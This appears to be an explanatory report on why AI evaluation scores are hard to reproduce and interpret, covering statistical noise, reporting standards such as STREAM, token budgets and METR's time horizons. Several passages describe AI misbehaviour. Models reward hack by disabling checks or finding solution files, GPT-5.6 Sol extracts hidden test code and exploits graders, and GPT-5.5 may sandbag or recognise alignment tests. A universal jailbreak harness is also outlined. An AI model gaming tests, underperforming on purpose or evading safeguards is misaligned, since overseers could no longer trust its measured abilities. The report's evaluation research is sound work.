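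Even a model that is still available may have changed. OpenAI promises not to alter a dated version in ways that affect its output, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown how well it keeps this promise in practice. A company that sells access to another developer's model can also change the model's behaviour, for example by storing its parameters at lower precision to save money.

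### Same model, same test, different score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. A model must fix each problem by changing the code, and automated tests check whether the fix works. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three openly available models on it in two harnesses and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

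Identical runs gave different results even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick the most likely token (a word or piece of a word). Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, after which the model planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched more widely and solved the task.

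Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the test measures. The average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero to make the test easier to repeat would have understated the model's ability, and the runs still would not have been identical.

The choice of harness affected scores much more than chance did. At the same temperature, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in the other. An outsider who doesn't know which harness the evaluator used could therefore miss the published score by almost 30 points without making a mistake. Differences in setup were also part of the dispute over how well OpenAI's o3 did on the mathematics test FrontierMath.

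Automated graders add variation of their own. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require a model to use outside tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, slightly more variation than expected if a weighted coin flip had decided each task in each run. Part of the reason is that the grader, a language model, writes new criteria each time it grades a task, so it can judge the same work by different standards. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it graded them again, even at a temperature of zero. If the grader is a commercial model, its developer can also update or retire it, which may shift later scores even if the model under test stays the same.

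Scores don't always vary this much. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that when the developers of this family of models, designed mainly for Arabic, ran each model three times on every test, almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The tests that varied most tended to be small, and the least stable one had only 100 questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also found small mathematics tests unstable, and found that the same model with the same settings scored differently on different computer clusters. An outsider should probably expect close agreement on a large test of short questions with a fixed grader, and less agreement when tasks are long, tests are small or grading is improvised. Many tests of dangerous abilities combine at least two of those last three conditions.

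### What 83 out of 100 proves

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), Canada's AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all similar questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.83 × 0.17 / 100, or about 3.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%.

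A second model answers 87 correctly, which gives an interval from about 79% to 92%. The two intervals overlap heavily, but intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, so an interval for the difference itself is a better guide. If each model had answered its own random set of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.0 points, and the interval would run from roughly −6 to +14. The second model could be clearly better or somewhat worse. With the same two percentages, the interval would exclude zero only if each model had answered more than about 600 questions.

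It might seem that the evaluator could fix this by asking the same 100 questions many times. That helps less than one might hope. With *n* items, each run *K* times,

$$\text{variance of the mean score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{items}}$ is the variance of the items' success rates, so it is large when the model finds some items easy and others impossible. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average across items of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance within an item whose success rate is *p*. It is large when the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these two sources of error "data noise" and "prediction noise". *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) credits Evan Miller, who published a paper on the subject in 2024, with setting out the statistics for language models.

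If the first model always gets the same 83 questions right and the same 17 wrong, $V_{\text{within}}$ is zero, and the standard error stays at 3.8 points however often the evaluator repeats the test. If the model instead has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, $V_{\text{items}}$ is zero, and ten runs cut the standard error to 1.2 points. Real models fall in between. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% on SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, the margin of error is about ±4.1 points for a single run and about ±3.6 points for an average of ten. After ten runs, the evaluator would do better to write new tasks than to keep repeating the same ones.

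Repeated runs are more useful if the question is only how well a model does on these particular 500 tasks, because the $V_{\text{items}}$ term then drops out. In its report AI 800-3 (February 2026), NIST separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized accuracy" on the wider class of questions that the benchmark represents. It tested statistical models for estimating both on 22 language models and three popular benchmarks. Readers need to know which kind of accuracy a published margin of error refers to before they can interpret it.

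An evaluator needs about 15.7 × (*σ*/*δ*)² runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of *δ* points on a fixed set of tasks at the usual 5% significance level. Here *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median *σ* of 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each system and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. They write that most researchers run each task once. Many published improvements of 2 or 3 points could be luck.

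Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. DeepSWE-preview in its better harness solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, which is the relevant rate for an attacker who can keep trying. It solved only 15.5% all five times, so a business that needs dependable work could rely on it for far fewer tasks.

The two models in the Canadian example probably answered the same 100 questions, in which case the evaluator can compare them question by question. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. In the most favourable case for the second model, it got four questions right that the first got wrong and never the reverse. But if the models were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same model one time in eight, so even in this case one run of 100 questions can't establish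 a 4-point difference.

Pairing helps much more on a larger test. Suppose two models score 83% and 87% on 1,000 questions and disagree on 80 of them, 60 of which favour the second model. The difference is 4 points, with a margin of error of 1.7 points, compared with 3.1 if the evaluator ignored the pairing. Without pairing, the evaluator would need more than three times as many questions for the same precision. Outsiders need the result for every question to calculate this, but most readers of a system card get only the two percentages.

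### How SWE-bench Verified changed from release to release

All of these calculations assume that both scores come from the same test. Developers used SWE-bench Verified to advertise how well their models could program, and readers routinely compared the scores even though the methods changed under the same name.

| Model | Tasks | Runs averaged | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | 4 | Later OpenAI models used the same subset |
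| Gemini 3 | 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool and submission tool |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | No planning tool, reasoning apparently off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |

Anthropic tested the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. Academic papers usually report a single run of all 500.

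Missing tasks alone can change a score. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on the full 500, depending on how it did on the other 23. If developers leave out tasks that are broken or unusually hard to run, the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. More runs make the average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it. Tools and reasoning can raise or lower the score, and the results for Devstral-2 suggest that their effect can be far larger than the gaps between leading models.

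There are decent reasons for some of these changes. More runs give a more reliable average, and developers train models to work with particular tools, so using one harness for every model could put some at a disadvantage. But a reader who sees a higher score for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5 can't tell how much of the gain came from the model rather than from turning on its reasoning. An outside evaluator could run each model in both a common harness and the developer's preferred one, and publish both scores. OpenAI has since stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because it no longer considers the benchmark a meaningful measure of programming ability.

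### What NIST and the international network ask evaluators to record

NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance for developers, buyers and third-party evaluators on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to the Princeton researchers, who submitted comments that March, the draft tells evaluators to document test settings, consider publishing item-level results as well as averages, and qualify their claims. It lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice and treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they used five per task in their own work on 14 leading models.

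Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union then agreed on guidance that builds on the draft. They belong to a network that used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and they completed the document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. Under the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, evaluators should keep full logs of what went into the model, what came out and how the model interacted with its surroundings. If a language model did the grading, they should keep its logs too. They should also record:

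- the version of the model and the company that served it
- the exact version of the evaluation code
- the prompts, the scoring rules and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- whether the model's safeguards were on
- the number of runs per item
- every change they made while improving the setup, with the reason and the effect

The last of these would have helped in the 50-server example, where three changes to the harness doubled the score. The network also wants evaluators to make such changes using one set of items, report results on another, and publish a margin of error.

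The guidance recommends checking for a badly served model by doing a small trial run and comparing the results with scores published by the developer or others. This is sensible because a large gap often comes from a fault in the setup. But evaluators who investigate only the scores that differ from the developer's will tend to agree with the developer, so they should record these investigations as well.

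The guidance mostly concerns what evaluators keep, but outsiders can't use a log that stays on the evaluator's own servers. The Canadian institute goes further and argues for openness by default, including the code or formula behind each measure and the prompt and version of any model used as a grader. It makes exceptions for dangerous material and for test items that could leak into training data. In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to show that their evaluations are reproducible.

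The network's document formally covers only automated tests that use existing benchmarks. It excludes tests of safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of agents that carry out long tasks with tools, though it notes that much of its advice also applies to agents. METR, SecureBio and UK AISI are best known for these excluded tests, and identical runs are most likely to produce different results on long agent tasks. The network also doesn't say what an evaluator should record first when they can't do everything. Logs and version numbers seem the obvious choice, because they are easy to save and nobody can recreate them once the model is no longer available.

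## Interpretability: what a reader must know to understand a score

An outsider with good logs and the right version of the model can repeat a test and still not know what the score means. A result is interpretable if a qualified reader can tell what it does and does not show. AI researchers also use "interpretability" for the study of a model's internal workings, but a reader does not need to know anything about those to understand a test result.

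Reproducible results can be hard to interpret. If three other teams repeated the 50-server test and got scores close to 40%, they still wouldn't know whether the model could break into a real company. Some results that nobody can reproduce are easier to interpret. Outsiders can't re-run METR's tests on the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR can explain what it tested and which conclusions the results support.

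Publishing more material doesn't necessarily help. Fifty transcripts of up to 300 commands each could run to 15,000 commands, and a reader who got through them all still wouldn't know what score the evaluator would have considered dangerous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) describes a tool that collects published AI test results. In the paper's interviews with people who use such results, those in policy roles stressed that officials have little time to piece together technical details. The tool therefore shows researchers a list of the missing settings, and shows officials the same record as a plain sentence explaining that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model.

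### Tasks that stand in for an ability

An evaluator can't observe a model's hacking ability directly, so it gives the model tasks and treats success as a sign of the ability. A test has construct validity if it measures what the evaluator claims it measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the ability precisely before they start, say what the definition leaves out, and, if the ability has several parts, measure each one separately.

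UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, shows why readers need to know which part of a task a model failed. The model did not complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) built around operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. UK AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) mention in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both of the institute's cyber ranges.

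The network also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards measuring whatever software can score. In capture-the-flag exercises, for example, a model succeeds by finding a hidden string, which provides no evidence about whether it could avoid detection, as a real attacker would have to.

### Three claims and the setups they need

A score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts claims into three types: that a model can do something, that it does better than another model, or that its safeguards withstand an attack. Evaluators should state which type of claim their test supports, because each needs a different setup.

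To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model keeps the information it needs. Testing without compaction would have understated the model's ability.

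To compare models, an evaluator must use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, in either one shared harness or a small set of harnesses fixed in advance. The 40% score in the 50-server example would be a poor basis for comparison because the engineers tuned the harness to one model. If another model scored 30% in that harness, some of the gap could come from the tuning.

UK AISI accepts low scores to make fair comparisons. When it tracks how fast models are improving at hacking, it uses a simple harness and stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that this artificially lowers success rates. But without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that the institute can't estimate how long a task has to be before they start to fail. It would be a mistake to quote these scores as the limits of what the models can do.

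A test of safeguards has to give testers skills and resources similar to those of the attackers they represent. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked across the harmful hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The experts then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and preserved it over long sessions. If they had only typed harmful questions into a chat window, they could have concluded at most that the safeguards resist simple prompting. A test with a budget that few criminals could afford, on the other hand, would exaggerate the risk.

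The playbook's advice on elicitation mostly works against OpenAI's short-term interests, because stronger harnesses make its models look more dangerous. Its advice on comparisons is less neutral, because it suggests Codex as an example of a shared harness for comparing coding agents, which could favour models that OpenAI trained to work with Codex. Devstral-2's results showed that the choice of harness can change a score a lot. The playbook also leaves out tests of tendencies such as lying, which OpenAI says need more research.

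### When a score is only a lower bound

Every test of an agent has a limit, often a number of tokens. In a UK AISI cyber range evaluation cited by OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. If the 59% is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, a model that had completed 10 steps of an attack would complete about 16. Each score shows what the model could do within its token budget, not that it is incapable of the remaining steps.

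UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the general rule that a score is a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test stops. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Longer tasks generally require more tokens, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important for judging danger.

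A low token cap can also understate the speed of progress. UK AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

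McFadyen and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, tested whether scores had stopped rising. They ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens, and calculated the rate of improvement at the end of each test:

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here *B* is the full budget and *y*(*B*) is the model's score, in per cent, after it has used *B* tokens. The result, *g*, is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept improving at the same rate. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as a plateau.

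If a model in the 50-server example had found 19 strings by the halfway point and 20 by the end, *g* would be 2/0.301, or about 6.6 points, so its score would still be rising. But each string is worth 2 points, so a single run can only give a *g* of zero or at least 6.6. An evaluator would need many more servers or repeated runs to show that the score had levelled off.

By this measure, all ten models tested on UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. UK AISI found that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. A low medical score on a modest budget may therefore be fairly close to what the model can do in that harness, but a low hacking score is often not close. Even after a score levels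 off, a better harness might raise it further.

The starting token budget can make the same research look alarming or reassuring. UK AISI's post reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two sets of programming tasks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The paper by McFadyen and colleagues reports gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on them. It starts from the largest budgets that evaluators commonly use, about 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, and the models had already made most of their gains by then. A reader who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge whether ordinary tests are adequate.

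Extra attempts raise scores too. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers and counted the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. That feedback is realistic for hackers, who usually find out quickly whether an attack has worked, but much less so for someone who asks a model a hard question because they don't know the answer.

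OpenAI recommends that evaluators also consider the expected cost of each success. Suppose an attempt costs $20 and one in 20 works. The success rate is only 5%, but a successful attack costs $400 on average, which many criminals could afford.

### Five ways a score can mislead

A score can be invalid even with a generous budget. OpenAI lists five problems that evaluators should check for every time. Shortcuts and contamination mainly make scores too high, refusals and deliberate underperformance make them too low, and broken test items can do either.

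Researchers call the use of shortcuts "reward hacking". For example, a model might find a solution file left on the test machine, or disable the check it is supposed to pass. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could handle fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes obtained this way. Readers need to know which successes the evaluator excluded and why, because reasonable people can disagree about which shortcuts count as cheating.

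A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the model's training data or the model can access them during the test. The model may then recall or look up an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

Refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous abilities because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose the model in the 50-server example refused to attack 15 of the servers. Its 20 strings would then come from 35 real attempts, a success rate of 57%, which is above the company's threshold of half. An attacker who got past the refusals might do about as well on those 15 servers, or much worse if they were harder. The evaluator should report the number of refusals so that readers don't count them all as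 failures of ability.

Broken items are tasks with a wrong answer key, a missing file, unclear instructions or an unfair scoring rule. If five of the 50 servers had no exploitable flaw, the model's score on the rest would be 20 out of 45, or 44%. OpenAI says such faults are common enough that every evaluator should look for them.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the hardest of the five to rule out. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by giving it reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still got nearly everything right. But in 52% of these cases, Apollo found clear signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it recognised the test. The international network points out that a model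 can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### The 28 criteria in STREAM

STREAM is a checklist of what developers should disclose about tests for dangerous abilities, with 28 criteria in six categories. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for tests of chemical and biological knowledge and skills. Their team included staff of METR and SecureBio and consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

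| Category | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat in question; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample item with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of items; answer format and scoring; source and quality of the answer key; for human graders, who they are, how they grade and how often they agree; for an automated grader, the model, its instructions and any check on its accuracy |
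| Model elicitation | 3 | Versions tested; active safeguards and attempts to bypass them; prompts, tools and other methods |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | With a human comparison, who took part, how they scored and under what conditions; without one, the reason and an alternative comparison |
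| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions and the evidence for them; what results would have changed them; expected near-term improvement; time for review before release; notable disagreements |

The criteria on threat relevance stop readers from mistaking a test of textbook biology for a test of whether a model could help build a weapon. They also show that high and low scores can support different conclusions. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a multiple-choice test is much easier than real laboratory work, and science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, but one that scores above 60% may or may not have it and needs more testing.

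The nine criteria on test construction stop readers from mistaking lucky guesses or generous grading for ability. Models can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using clues in the wording. Automated graders also have biases, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that these graders can favour models from their own family.

The elicitation criteria help readers avoid mistaking a refusal or a weak harness for a lack of ability. A version without safeguards doesn't always score higher than one with them. On two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's system card for o1, the version without safeguards did worse, perhaps because the training that removed refusals had also damaged that version's skills.

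A single average can hide the effect of chance and rare dangerous answers. The performance criteria therefore cover the margin of error and suggest that evaluators also report the best score, because one excellent answer about a pathogen could be more worrying than a hundred mediocre ones. Reporting results under other conditions also makes it harder for a developer to publish only the setup in which its model looks best.

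Without a baseline, readers may treat a score as a level of skill. "Above human average" is no more helpful unless the evaluators specify which humans they mean. A comparison group of experts who were poorly paid, rushed or working outside their field will score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

The last category prevents readers from assuming that a company's decision followed directly from the scores. A company that doesn't say in advance which results would lead it to raise its risk rating can explain away almost any score. McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to disclose how long staff had to consider the results and whether they disagreed, since a unanimous judgement after two weeks is better evidence than a contested one after two days.

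The graders award one point for each criterion a report satisfies and half a point if it meets only the minimum. The information must be in the report itself, even if it is public elsewhere. Developers can leave out hazardous details if a trusted outsider has seen those details and vouches for them.

STREAM grades the reporting and not the quality of the test, so a report could earn full marks for a bad test. For example, an evaluator that never checked its automated grader still gets full credit on that criterion if it admits this and briefly explains why. A high mark means that a biologist has enough information to criticise the test, but it is not evidence that the model is safe.

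### Three system cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly because the cards were among the most detailed available. For most of the chemical and biological tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting separately and wrote down their reasons, but only one person did the initial grading for Gemini. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases, and invited the companies to object before finalising the grades.

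A test usually has either human graders or an automated grader, and either a human baseline or some other comparison, so at most 23 of the 28 criteria normally apply to it. Sixteen of those 23 were at least partly met by at least one system card for at least one test, and eight of the 16 were fully met. No system card even partly met the other seven. None printed an example question, described its elicitation in enough detail or stated what results would have changed its conclusions about risk.

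The figure of 16 is generous because it combines the best reporting from all three companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each met no more than 11 criteria for any single test, even counting those met only partly, and Google met no more than five. Reporting also varied within a system card. OpenAI met 11 criteria for one laboratory test but only eight for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Much of the missing information, such as the number of questions or the human expert scores from a benchmark's original paper, would have been easy to add.

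The best example of a misleading result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a format where the model must identify every correct statement in a list. OpenAI used an easier format with a single correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. A reader would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

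Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. The harder format can also magnify small differences. Suppose each question had five statements and the model judged each one independently. A model that was right about 81% of single statements would get all five right 35% of the time (0.81⁵), and one that was right about 85% would do so 44% of the time (0.85⁵). A gain of 4 points in judging statements would become a gain of 9 points in the score. The harder format is better at detecting progress, but neither its gain of 9 points nor the easier format's gain of zero is the "true" improvement.

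The format is probably only part of the explanation. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio's elicitation may have differed. OpenAI stated in its system card that it used the single-answer format. It could hardly have flagged the difference from SecureBio's recommended method, which SecureBio published only later. For another test, ProtocolQA, OpenAI explained clearly that it had replaced multiple choice with open-ended answers.

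Google's system card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the six tests and found that Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the others. They caution that the virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder format of the test than Gemini did.

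Anthropic's system card reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required facts that anyone could look up or plans that would take real expertise. One question with the dangerous details blacked out would have helped a lot. The set is also small, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points.

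All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading the companies against their own reporting standard. The companies published the system cards before STREAM existed, so the grades don't show that anyone ignored it. Three documents from early 2025 are also weak evidence about reporting in late 2026. Reed and colleagues thought system cards were generally becoming more detailed.

### What 102,000 published results leave out

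Reuel and colleagues looked at far more results in much less depth. By June 2026 their database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of them general tests of ability. They grade the information needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature and the maximum length of a reply, separately from the information needed to understand it. The latter includes the benchmark's purpose, the definition of the ability it tests, the scoring rules and the known limitations.

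Of the 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of scoring it, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Some 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. The documentation of the benchmarks was also thin. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information Reuel and colleagues looked for, which is three of 28 fields. (These fields are unrelated to STREAM's 28 criteria.)

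Some of these gaps probably come from the database. It draws on leaderboards, files from testing software and volunteers' contributions, so a field can be empty because nobody copied the information. For example, developers have published at least some of their settings for SWE-bench Verified, so a figure of zero seems too low. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the source that Reuel and colleagues used for background information. The median benchmark therefore had none, which may partly explain its low mark. Still, readers who rely on leaderboards see much the same bare scores that the database contains.

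Independent confirmation was rare, since 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues didn't allow for chance in that threshold, so some of the 94 disagreements are probably noise. Readers can't tell which ones without the number of runs and the settings behind each score.

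## A hard case: three capability estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published three estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest. All three came from the same test and differed only in how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement, but it still drew a conclusion about risk.

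### How METR turns test results into hours

METR expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when METR predicts that the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

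The version METR used for Sol, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The long tasks are much less well measured. When METR (2026) released this version in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

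The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. METR's software finds the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar ones. To get a margin of error, the software refits the curve to many random samples of the families, tasks and attempts.

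Because *h* comes from a curve, it can be longer than any task in the test. Version 1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, and none over 30 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### How Sol cheated

METR defined cheating in this test as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallows. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

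METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated in ReAct, a harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
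| Not at all (attempts dropped) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Beyond 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the interval for dropped attempts, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. One reason is that some strategies count as cheating only if the task rules them out. The model's habits probably matter too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI's system card attributed Sol's misbehaviour partly to "interpreting user instructions too permissively". A model with that habit might cheat less if each task spelled out what it must not do. Another evaluator with stricter prompts could therefore find less cheating in Sol, and the three estimates would be closer together.

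### A toy fit through two points

An invented example shows how one scoring decision can change the horizon so much. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of its attempts at 8-hour tasks. On 32-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 20% of attempts, passes by cheating in 35%, and fails in 45%. Because there are only two points, METR's formula fits them exactly.

| Cheats in the toy example | Success on 32-hour tasks | Slope *b* | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
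|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 20% | 1.29 | 11 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Dropped | 31% (20 of 65) | 0.88 | 13 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Passed | 55% | 0.15 | 125 hours | 38 seconds |

If cheats count as failures, the success rate falls from 60% to 20% between the two lengths, and the curve crosses 50% at about 11 hours. If they count as successes, the rate falls only to 55%. The curve is then nearly flat and doesn't reach 50% until about 125 hours, almost four times the length of the longest task. On such a flat curve, small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. If the rate on the long tasks were 58% instead of 55%, the horizon would be about 7,200 hours, and at 60% there would be no horizon because the curve would never fall to 50%.

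The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time, shows how uninformative the flat curve is. This horizon falls from nearly four hours to 38 seconds when cheating attempts count as successes, even though cheating on long tasks can't have made the model worse at short ones. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a better result at one end can distort the prediction at the other.

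Something similar happens with real data. In a check of its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because perfect scores on the short tasks made the curve steeper.

Dropping the cheating attempts barely changes the horizon in the toy example, but it raised METR's estimate for Sol from 11.3 to 71 hours. METR explains that this left no data for several informative long tasks. The toy model still has 65 of every 100 attempts at its long tasks, which is enough to lower the curve.

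### Choosing a rule for cheating

Each rule assumes something different about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheats as failures assumes it would have failed every time, counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded every time, and dropping them assumes it would have done about as well as in its honest attempts at the same task. In the toy example, the test shows only that the model's honest success rate on long tasks is between 20% and 55%.

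Dropping the attempts in which the model cheated probably biases the capability estimate upward. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts are the ones that were going well.

METR's standard rule seems the best default for comparing models because it gives credit only for work that a model did properly. It is less suitable for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly, so the rule can understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes measures how often the model passes by any means. That could interest a security team, since breaking into the grading software takes some skill, but it is poor evidence that the model can do a week of engineering work.

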